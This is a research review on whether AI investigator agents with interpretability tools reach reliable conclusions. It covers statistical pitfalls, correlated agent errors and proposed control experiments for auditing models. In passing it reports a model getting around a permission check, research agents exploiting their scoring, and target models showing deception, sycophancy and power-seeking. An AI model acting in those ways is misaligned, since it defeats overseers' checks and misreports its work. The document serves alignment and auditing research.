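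Karvonen and colleagues consider what their results mean for Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. These reports sometimes use interpretability tools to support claims about what a model believed, such as that it regarded getting around a permission check as legitimate. Such a claim is reassuring only if the model would have left the check alone had it thought otherwise, so it depends on a claim about causes even though it doesn't directly predict the result of any edit. Most of these case studies also lack a comparison with someone who had only read the transcript, so nobody can tell how much the tools added. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that their results neither validate nor invalidate this use of the tools, and that causal claims based on tool readings are only "suggestive evidence" for now.

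The transcript isn't a reliable guide either. When Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and its written reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list. After the agent moved it to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, so anyone who relied on the model's reasoning would have accepted the wrong cause.

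### Reverse inference

Neuroscientists have long argued about a similar inference, in which a researcher sees activity in a region on a brain scan and concludes that a mental process occurred because earlier studies found activity there during that process. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) calls this reverse inference. In one of its examples, researchers scanned rats and concluded, from activity in a brain region associated with reward, that nursing pups is more rewarding than cocaine.

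The inference would be safe if the region were active only during that process. To see how far this is from true, Poldrack searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in part of Broca's area, a region on the left side of the brain that many researchers associate with language.

| | Region active | Region not active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language studied | 166 | 703 | 869 |
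| Something else studied | 199 | 2,154 | 2,353 |

The region was active in 19.1% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others. If someone thinks beforehand that a task is equally likely to involve language or not, then seeing activity should raise the probability of language to

$$\frac{0.191 \times 0.5}{0.191 \times 0.5 + 0.085 \times 0.5} \approx 0.69$$

Activity in the region raises the odds that a comparison involved language by a factor of about 2.3, which by a common convention is weak evidence. Language comparisons made up only 27% of the database, so even among the 365 comparisons with activity in the region, 55% were about something else.

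Poldrack thought reverse inference could still help researchers discover new facts, and that they could strengthen it by choosing more selective regions. Shrinking the region from a 20-millimetre cube to a 4-millimetre one raised the factor from 2.3 to 4.5. Researchers can also look for support in behaviour. Greene and colleagues found that certain brain regions responded differently to moral dilemmas such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save several others, and inferred that these dilemmas engage emotion. Poldrack thought this inference was stronger because people also took longer to approve of such acts than to reject them.

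Neuroscientists still disagree about that case. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a 2025 critique, repeats the objection that the regions take part in too many processes for the scans to test the theory well. But *When fixing problems kills personal development* (2023) argues that some researchers have gone too far in rejecting all reverse inferences. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018) describes a more direct remedy, which is to analyse many studies together to account for all the tasks that activate a region.

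An agent that reads SAE labels makes the same inference. A label based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly gives little information about how often the feature is active for other reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature labelled "deception" is active in 80% of the replies in which a model deceives someone and in 10% of all other replies. If one reply in a hundred is deceptive, an active feature raises the probability of deception from 1% to only about 7%. The feature could still be useful for deciding which replies to check.

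### The dead salmon

A reverse inference assumes that the region really was active. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, showed that a common way of analysing scans could produce false activity. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The analysis found places in the fish where the signal appeared to respond.

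A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small volumes, and the software tests each one. If each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false positive, about 130 volumes will appear active by luck. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. The simplest method divides the acceptable overall error rate by the number of tests, which here gives $0.05/130{,}000 \approx 0.0000004$. When Bennett and colleagues reanalysed the salmon with a correction, all the activity disappeared, according to Science News' *Trawling the brain*. Most researchers already used such corrections. Bennett told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that the aim was to persuade the minority who didn't.

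Agents with interpretability tools can be misled in a similar way. In CHIVE, one SAE call could return 15 feature labels at each of 32 positions, so five calls could return 2,400 labels. If only one label in a thousand happened to fit a particular false hypothesis, the agent could expect to see two or three that seemed to support it.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues looked for the same problem in research on AI models. They gave BERT, an early language model, random weights, so it had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and searched its activations for patterns that went with positive or negative reviews. Many of these patterns passed the usual test of statistical significance, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) had some success telling positive reviews from negative ones.

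Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the individual patterns, but it would not account for the probe's result. A network with random weights still gives each word a consistent signature, so a classifier can learn that the signature of "awful" goes with bad reviews even though the network has learned nothing about reviews. To find out what training contributed, researchers need to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and see whether the trained one gives a clearly stronger result. Twenty copies can be enough. If training made no difference, the probability that the trained network would give a stronger result than all 20 is at most $1/21$, just under the usual 5% limit.

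A random network is a weak baseline, however, and Méloux and colleagues think a deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same evidence. Suppose either of two components can produce a model's answer alone. An agent that disables one of them will see no change in the answer and may conclude that the component does nothing. If the agent instead disables everything except that component, the answer still doesn't change, and it may conclude that the component is solely responsible for the answer. Both measurements are correct. Disabling the two components together would resolve the conflict, but an agent has no reason to try that unless it suspects a backup.

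Some researchers reply that better methods will solve these problems without a general reform of statistics. Méloux and colleagues answer that many of the improvements so far are statistical corrections under other names. They also exempt exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. Defenders of tool-led inquiry should be comfortable with that exemption, but it doesn't cover an agent's final report. A reader also can't tell from a plausible explanation whether the agent did more than explore.

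### Good features from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-network test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on ordinary versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, and on versions with random weights. To score each feature, they had a language model read texts that activate it and write an explanation. A language model then judged from the explanation whether words marked in texts really activate the feature.

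For the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, features from the trained and random versions got similar scores. Heap and colleagues also tried a control in which each word received a new random signature every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The random networks apparently preserved the identity of the words. An explanation such as "activates on the word *Tuesday*" can therefore be accurate without revealing anything the network has learned.

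Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs find something real in trained models. Features from trained networks responded to a wider range of words, especially in later layers, while features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores do distinguish trained from random single-layer networks, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap for small models. In another earlier study, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Even given these findings, a good score doesn't show that training produced the feature, which matters most for an agent that sees only the labels.

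In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the language model, fixing or restricting parts of it at random values during training. The features still scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. These SAEs also did about as well as normal ones when researchers used their features to edit a model's behaviour (0.73 compared with 0.72).

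In one of these versions, training could still have taught the SAEs something useful. Each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction, but it could also reach a similarity of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a real concept at right angles to the starting direction.

Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data is harder to dismiss. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of SAE to recover them. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as good, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The features they found were mostly the common ones. An agent using an SAE to look for an unusual motive would therefore be looking for the kind of feature the SAE is most likely to miss.

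SAE readings can still be useful. When the AuditBench agent found that a target was biased against AI regulation, the SAE's labels suggested the topic, and the target's answers confirmed the bias.

### Oracles that answer from the nearby text

An activation oracle answers in sentences, so its readings are easy to use but hard to check. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested oracles for Qwen3 models on realistic safety-related tasks. They asked the oracles what the target model was thinking or unsure about as it worked through math, physics and logic problems. A judge model rated 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. For instance, "The model is uncertain about its calculations" is true of most attempts at arithmetic. An agent that expects to find uncertainty will see this answer as confirmation, even though the oracle might have given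 it for almost any problem.

More specific answers were often wrong. When the target was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle's answer was about the letters in the word "BANANA". When the target was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the answer mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens.

A correct answer is not necessarily good evidence either. The oracle may have reconstructed the nearby text from the activation and answered from that, a known fault called text inversion. This fault is likely, because much of an oracle's training consists of guessing the words near an activation. If the target has just written about modular arithmetic and the oracle reports uncertainty about modular arithmetic, the agent has learned nothing it couldn't have read in the text.

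Jakkli and colleagues therefore designed tasks in which the nearby text doesn't help. In one, the target worked on a puzzle either with all the necessary information or with some of it missing. The researchers made the target produce the same words at a certain point in both cases, so that only its internal state could differ. They then asked the oracle whether information was missing. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 pairs. In another task, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem just before the target gave it. It kept returning the same few numbers, such as 10, whatever the problem.

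The oracle may also answer from its own knowledge, because it is a language model too. Jakkli and colleagues asked oracles whether a Chinese model was hiding information about subjects such as Falun Gong, a banned religious movement. The oracles did at least as well when they received no activations. This makes it harder to separate the effect of tools on findings from the effect of prior beliefs, since this tool has prior beliefs of its own. An agent that uses such a tool may mistake another language model's guess for evidence about the target. The conference version of the work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), recommends that researchers always test an oracle without activations for comparison.

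Oracles did better on some tasks. When researchers steered a target very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle's output mentioned the sea and adventure, even though another language model detected no change in the target's text. This fits the pattern in auditing games, where a tool can detect that training has pushed the target in an unusual direction.

The poor result on one further task, detecting when a target had changed its answer to please the user, may be partly due to how researchers read the oracle. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On a similar task, their yes-or-no answers were right only half the time, but the probabilities they gave to "Yes" separated the two kinds of case well, with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. An agent that receives only the oracle's words would see "No" each time and miss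 the information in those probabilities.

Better training has made oracles more specific and less likely to make things up, though they still do so often. Researchers can also ask an oracle the same question ten times and keep only the answers on which at least eight attempts agree. On a task of finding a secret word, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left about four fifths of the cases without an answer. This method would be less likely to catch an error that the oracle makes every time, such as giving 10 as the answer to every problem.

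## Does agreement among many automated researchers count as confirmation?

Running many automated researchers on one investigation can't remove an error that occurs every time, and neither can repeating a question to an activation oracle. If 16 copies of an agent all report that a target is sycophantic, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 16 independent researchers, because the copies run on the same language model, use the same tools, and often work towards the same scoring rule. A false tool reading can mislead all of them, they may all expect sycophancy before they start, and the scoring rule may reward all of them for reporting it.

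Agreement among automated researchers is weak evidence for a conclusion if they would probably have agreed on it even if it were false. Suppose the agents would all report sycophancy 90% of the time when it is present and 60% of the time when it isn't. Their agreement then raises the probability of sycophancy from 50% to only 60%. In AuditBench, where agents mislabelled a peppy target as sycophantic, more runs might only have repeated the mistake.

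Pooling runs, as Anthropic did in its audits, can help even when no two runs agree, because one good idea in ten reports gives researchers something to follow up.

### The effective number of opinions

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much a group of similar opinions is worth. Suppose each of $n$ agents is wrong on a share $p$ of questions, and let $r$ be the correlation between the errors of any two agents. If $r$ is 0, knowing that one agent is wrong doesn't help to predict whether another is. If $r$ is 1, they are always wrong on the same questions. As *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives, the share of agents that are wrong on a question has variance

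$$\frac{p(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)r]}{n}$$

With $m$ independent agents, the variance would be $p(1-p)/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.3$, 16 agents count as $16/5.5 \approx 2.9$ independent ones. A thousand would count as only 3.3, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had already made the general point that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

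Several experiments have measured $r$ for language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gives figures for models answering forecasting questions.

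| Group | Correlation between errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Ten forecasters running on the same model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Nine judges from seven model families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two kinds of prompt | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

All nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 questions. Those answers were right 90.9% of the time, but independent judges of the same ability would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

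Using models from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time as judges, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, although some of the answers may have been in their training data. When Hossain and colleagues added weaker models to the three judges, the group's errors became more independent, but the accuracy of its majority vote fell from 93.3% to 91.5%.

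These models were judging and forecasting. Investigator agents choose their own experiments, which could make their errors less similar, but their shared tools could have the opposite effect.

The formula also doesn't explain why errors are correlated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool gives a false reading in 10% of investigations and every agent believes it. In the rest, each agent is independently right 80% of the time. The correlation between any two agents' errors is then about 0.29. A majority of 101 agents would be right in 90% of investigations, and adding more agents wouldn't help, because none of them can correct the false reading.

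### Nine agents on one research problem

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described what happened when nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on one problem. The problem was how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

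$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained strong model} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, but they shared code and posted findings to a common forum.

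The researchers had given each of these agents a different, deliberately vague direction. For example, one was to use interpretability tools and another was to think about reweighting the training data. They also ran a team of nine without assigned directions. To compare the two teams, they had Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families of method and calculated the entropy of the result:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

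Here $p_i$ is the share of agents working on family $i$. If all nine agents work on different families, the entropy is 3.17 bits. If seven work on one family and the other two each work on a separate family, it is 0.99 bits.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They progressed more slowly than agents with assigned directions and finished with a lower score, though it was still almost triple the human score. An observer who judged by agreement might have concluded that self-training was the most promising approach, but the agents with assigned directions found something better. This is good evidence that convergence can mislead, although it comes from only one team with assigned directions and one without.

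In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but these also leaned heavily towards self-training. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it.

Agents also did worse with an imposed workflow than with none. The workflow required them to propose ideas, write a plan, write code, run a quick check, train fully and then analyse the results. These fixed steps led them to run full experiments before they had tested the assumptions behind an idea. Agents that were free to choose their own steps first ran tests that needed little compute. The researchers describe these findings as consistent across many development runs but not confirmed at full scale.

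To check whether the score of 0.97 reflected a generally good way to learn from a weak teacher, the researchers tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer there. A third test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training systems, and the improvement of half a percentage point was too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect that they set up this test badly, but they also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on. Nine agents working with the same models and data could all do this, so agreement among them would not reveal it.

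### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August 2026 follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 retrained a small open model, trying to improve its scores on three to five public benchmarks without damaging its general abilities.

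The agents could use almost any training method and could build their data from templates, public datasets and the small model's own output, but they could not use benchmark questions, write the training answers themselves, or get answers from a larger model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. Before the agents started, four other agents searched the literature and wrote a survey for all of them to read. The agents also shared a forum and a leaderboard.

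Their best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. In both projects, some agents also found ways to exploit the scoring.

Of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed, 56% mainly used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. Another 28% used preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and 14% used self-distillation, which trains it to match the outputs of another version of itself. Only two methods used reinforcement learning, one of the main ways of training language models. No rule prohibited it, and the researchers attribute its near absence to the 30-minute limit.

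For seven of the ten failures, a single type of training accounted for at least 88% of the proposals. On power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation. On sycophancy, 98% involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one published technique. The most common type differed between failures, so the agents were not repeating one method everywhere. The researchers attribute the clustering to the dominant literature on each failure. The forum probably contributed too, because agents could read each other's results and extend each other's code. The 98% agreement on sycophancy therefore doesn't represent hundreds of separate judgements that this technique is best.

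Changing the permitted methods changed what the agents proposed. The researchers reran the sycophancy project with three restricted menus:

| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, any data the main project allowed | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Anything the main project allowed | 26.4% |

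Once self-distillation was available, 84% of the methods that preserved the model's abilities used it. Before that, more than 150 attempts under each of the narrower menus had made little progress. Someone who saw only those attempts could easily have concluded that training does little for sycophancy in this model. Their results would have agreed because the attempts had the same limits. With one run per menu on one failure, the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between 4.5% and 18.7% is large.

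Clustering did less harm here than in the April project. The researchers compared 30 runs that started from an experienced human researcher's idea with 30 that did not, and the two groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. A likely reason for the difference from April is that the literature survey already gave the agents good places to start, though they also ran on a newer model.

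Other methods also worked well, however. In two further runs, on sycophancy and power-seeking, an agent could try a method only if a judge model considered it novel enough. These runs matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmark. In separate Petri audits, the novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy. The agents' convergence on their usual methods was therefore evidence that those methods worked, but not that the alternatives were worse.

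### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

Human researchers who choose their own methods often disagree about the same data. The best-known demonstration is the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study, which Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published in 2020. *fMRI data of mixed gambles* reports that they scanned 108 people doing a task used to study decisions under risk. They gave the data to 70 teams, who used their usual methods to answer yes or no to nine hypotheses, each linking activity in a particular brain region to a particular feature of the task.

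*The HCP multi-pipeline dataset* (2023) notes that no two teams analysed the data in the same way. According to figures in *The Failure of Blobology*, the share of teams answering yes ranged from about 6% to 84% depending on the hypothesis, and was between 22% and 37% for five of the hypotheses. When 33% of teams say yes, two teams picked at random disagree about $2 \times 0.33 \times 0.67 \approx 44\%$ of the time.

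If the organisers had given all 70 teams one program with fixed settings, the teams would have produced the same map and probably the same answers, and nobody would have learned that the answers depended on the settings. Likewise, when 70 copies of an agent use one fixed analysis tool, nobody can tell from their agreement whether the answer depends on the tool's settings.

But the yes-or-no format exaggerated how much the teams disagreed. Before answering, a team typically hid every part of its map where the statistic fell below a threshold. With a threshold of 3, two teams that get 2.9 and 3.1 give opposite answers, although their results are nearly identical. *Go Figure* (2025) compared the complete maps and found that they differed mainly in the strength of the effects, and much less in their direction or location. *Processing, evaluating and understanding FMRI data with afni_proc.py*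 (2024) likewise argues that applying a threshold before comparing results biases the comparison towards disagreement. Agents that must end with a single label have the same problem, so their report format can create disagreement, just as a shared tool can hide it.

Combining the teams' results as if they came from 70 separate experiments would also be a mistake. Suppose every team gets a weak result of $z = 1$, one standard error above zero. The usual method for combining independent studies multiplies the average by $\sqrt{70}$, giving a seemingly overwhelming $z \approx 8.4$. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* (Lefort-Besnard, Nichols and Maumet, 2025) develops corrections for the correlation between analyses. If that correlation is 0.5, the effective number of analyses is $70/35.5 \approx 2$, and the combined result is only $z \approx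 1.4$. Another of the paper's methods gives less weight to near-duplicates, so 35 almost identical analyses count for little more than one. None of these corrections can fix a fault in the scans, because every team used the same ones.

### Many AI analysts, one dataset

Agents with enough freedom also disagree. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran agents 4,946 times on three questions, each with its own dataset. The first was whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, a question 29 human teams had already studied. The others were whether AI assistance slows programmers down and a question about television news and political views. The agents ran on four language models with five sets of instructions, and could write their own code and choose their statistical methods.

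Independent runs often reached opposite conclusions, even among the 67% that passed an AI auditor's check. On the question about television news, the estimated effects ranged from negative to positive. Using the same language model therefore doesn't guarantee the same conclusion. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) also found that models can write different analyses when every setting is the same.

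The share of runs supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between agents told that it was implausible and agents encouraged to search for supporting results. Simply telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made much less difference. Agents that were all encouraged to find support could agree for that reason alone.

A spread of answers still doesn't show that agents have covered the reasonable possibilities. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compared human and AI analyses of the football data, scoring each conclusion from a firm no to a firm yes. The overall answers were similar, with a yes from 76% of human analyses and 86% of AI analyses. But the human conclusions were spread fairly evenly, while the AI conclusions formed two tight clusters, a moderate yes and a weak no. Bertran and colleagues warn that their agents may share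 blind spots from training. Some agents in their pilot runs also repeated the published finding without analysing the data.

Sorting agents' choices into a fixed list of categories can hide disagreement, even when the agents chose freely. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) report in *ForkSCOPE* that about a third of 1,120 analytic decisions recovered from the work of Bertran and colleagues did not fit the categories used to describe them, and that one such decision changed a conclusion. Balaji and colleagues instead build the list from the agents' code, so that it can include choices nobody anticipated.

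Even among human researchers, it is hard to explain why results differ. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 71 teams reported estimates for a single question about immigration. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive. Neither the researchers' expertise nor their existing opinions explained the spread. Small choices made during an analysis can add up, so the tools available and prior beliefs are probably not the only things that affect the result.

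### Similar ideas from different models

Agents can also agree because they never generate the alternatives. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) collected 11,683 published papers and identified four to eight earlier works that probably inspired each one. They gave the titles and abstracts of those earlier works to nine language models, asked for a new research idea, and had another model classify the results.

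12.1% of the human ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of research, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main approach in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas. On a scale where 1 means an even spread across seven kinds of motivation, the human ideas scored 0.93 and the models' ideas scored between 0.55 and 0.76. The models came from five families, including Claude, Gemini and GPT, so this pattern is not limited to one company.

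Part of the difference may come from the task. The models had instructions to look for gaps across the papers they received, which encourages ideas that connect those papers. The human authors had read much more and had no such instructions. The comparison is therefore better evidence that models respond similarly to the same prompt than that they are unable to produce other ideas.

In a pilot for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), Claude Haiku suggested one research direction to each of 24 researchers in three areas of AI, and even in this small sample, some suggestions repeated each other.

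### When convergence means the answer is right

If a question has one right answer and the evidence is good, competent agents should agree on it. Treating all agreement as suspicious would mean trusting agents less as they improved. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that nobody can say models agree "too much" without first deciding how much agreement to expect, and that the expected level depends on how hard the questions are.

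Suppose every agent gets the easy half of a set of investigations right, and each agent is right 60% of the time on the hard half, independently of the others. Across the whole set, the agents' errors still have a correlation of 0.25, but a majority of 101 agents would be right about 99% of the time. In the example with the false tool reading, the correlation was similar, at 0.29, but the majority could be right at most 90% of the time. The effective number is similar in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish shared difficulty from a shared fault.

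Kohli tried to separate the effect of shared faults from that of question difficulty, using disagreement among 100 people as a measure of difficulty. On the main dataset, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall compared with independent judges. A finer measure left between 66% and 87% of the shortfall unexplained across the datasets. This suggests that shared faults matter a great deal, though the measure would miss any questions that are hard for language models but easy for people.

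It is most useful to measure how often agents agree when they are wrong. Researchers can do this in auditing games, where they already know the answer. If 16 runs rarely settle on the same wrong behaviour, their agreement about an unfamiliar target deserves more weight. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. The rate of shared error measured on known targets may not carry over to a new target that differs much from them.

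Agents' agreement is better evidence when it follows results than when it was there from the first proposal. In the August project, agents working on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) began mostly with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimisation about halfway through, after it performed better. Agents did the same when working on models' failure to express uncertainty. But agents that share a leaderboard may all be responding to one lucky score.

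Human teams can agree because they have read the same papers. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 teams analysed data from a technique that uses light to measure blood oxygen in the brain. They agreed most on hypotheses for which the literature was clear. Most teams rejected the hypotheses with weaker or inconsistent support in the literature, even though the organisers expected them to be valid. Someone who relied only on the vote counts would have rejected those hypotheses too.

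Results that the agents could not see or optimise are better evidence than agreement among the agents. In the August project, the leading method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on larger models. These results give Chen, Wen and Kirchner good reason to believe that the methods reduce the failures, and that reason would be just as good if only one agent had proposed each method.

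## How to test whether a conclusion comes from the tools

If every agent in a group has the same tools, researchers can't tell from the agents' agreement how much the tools contributed to it. To find out, they can change the tools and keep everything else the same.

### Swapping the menu

In a menu-swap experiment, the same agent investigates the same target many times with the same instructions and budget, and only the available tools change. AuditBench comes close to this design, but its main results are counts of how often the agent found the implanted behaviour. Researchers can also learn about the tools from wrong answers, so they should record every hypothesis the agent considers, when it first appears, and whether the agent later drops it.

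They should then repeat the experiment with a second language model, because the three views make different predictions about the two kinds of change:

| View | New menu: early hypotheses | New menu: final conclusions | New language model, same menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods decide findings | Large shift | Large shift | Small shift |
| Tool-led inquiry is sound | Large shift | Small shift, if the agent can test its ideas independently | No firm prediction |
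| Prior beliefs matter more | Small shift | Small shift | Large shift |

The menus should differ in what they can show, and the targets should include some behaviours that are hard to guess.

An experiment could mistake the effect of extra computation for the effect of a tool. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate agents' tools and written instructions ("skills"), separates the combined effect of a tool and the extra computation it uses from the tool's effect when agents with and without it have the same spending limit. In one study the review describes, add-ons for web-browsing agents often stopped looking useful once the agent without them could take 15 steps instead of 10 and received trimmed versions of the pages.

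Researchers also need to compare all the runs from each tool menu, including those in which the agent never opened the new tool. Zhang gives an example in which a tool does nothing and half of all runs succeed with or without it. If the agent happens to open the tool only in runs that succeed, those runs have a 100% success rate. Comparing them with runs in which the tool was unavailable makes the tool appear to raise the success rate by 50 percentage points.

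Merely listing a tool may also change what an agent does. According to Zhang, *The Regression Tax* (2026) documents tasks that an agent passed without a skill library and failed with one, even though it never read any of the skills. The study ran each condition only once per task, so some of these failures may have been due to chance.

### Measuring the shift

Suppose a share $p_i$ of the runs with one menu end in conclusion $i$, and a share $q_i$ of the runs with another menu do. The distance between the two sets of conclusions is half the sum of the absolute differences:

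$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two menus never lead to the same conclusion. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Conclusion | Menu A | Menu B | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Self-preservation | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| A hidden motive | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

The distance is $\frac{1}{2}(0.30 + 0 + 0.30) = 0.30$, so 30% of the runs with menu A would have to end differently to match menu B.

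Researchers need targets with known right answers, because the distance doesn't show whether the change was for the better. Menu B raises the success rate from 20% to 50% if the target has a hidden motive, but lowers it from 50% to 20% if the target is sycophantic. If the right answer is self-preservation, the success rate is 30% with both menus, so counting only successes would not reveal the shift.

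One target is not enough to show that a shift in conclusions is useful, because a tool whose output always suggests a hidden motive will appear to work well on any target that has one. The experiment should include targets with different right answers, and some ordinary models with nothing implanted, to test whether the tool moves conclusions towards the truth on each.

Chance will also produce some distance. If three conclusions are equally likely and the menu makes no difference, two batches of 16 runs will be about 0.20 apart on average, and two batches of 97 about 0.08. Researchers can estimate the distance due to chance in their own data by repeatedly reassigning the runs to the two menus at random and recalculating the distance. Whoever sorts the agents' written conclusions into categories shouldn't know which menu each agent had.

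### Four controls

A tool can change an agent's conclusions by giving it information about the target, by suggesting ideas that would apply to any target, or simply by taking up its time. Comparing several versions of the menu can separate these effects, as in this invented example:

| What the agent has besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No other tool | 45% |
| A placebo tool, with plausible but uninformative output | 40% |
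| Real output from the wrong target | 43% |
| Real output from the right target | 55% |

The tool raises the success rate by 10 points overall. Having something extra to read lowers it by 5 points, general ideas from real output raise it by 3, and information about this particular target raises it by 12. Some of those 12 points may reflect the harm done by output from the wrong target, which can mislead.

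The no-tool control is common. AuditBench had a chat-only condition, and Karvonen and colleagues compared their tools with reading only the conversation. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) pairs an agent that has activation tools with a nearly identical agent that doesn't, and runs each five times.

If the tool is a language model, researchers can also keep the tool and withhold the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues did this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), using factual questions such as which currency a country uses. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to answer from activations was right 64% of the time on average, and so was the ordinary version when it saw only the original text. With Ministral, the text-only version did better, by 68% to 61%. An agent could therefore have learned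 as much about these questions by reading the text.

A placebo tool is harder to build, because its output has to look real. An SAE with a random dictionary is one option, but it may still provide some information. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAEs to examine predictions about clinical trials, found that features from a trained SAE detected 58 attributes of the trials, while features from an untrained random dictionary of the same size detected 19. A real SAE with shuffled labels would be a stricter placebo, because the labels would read naturally but no longer match the features.

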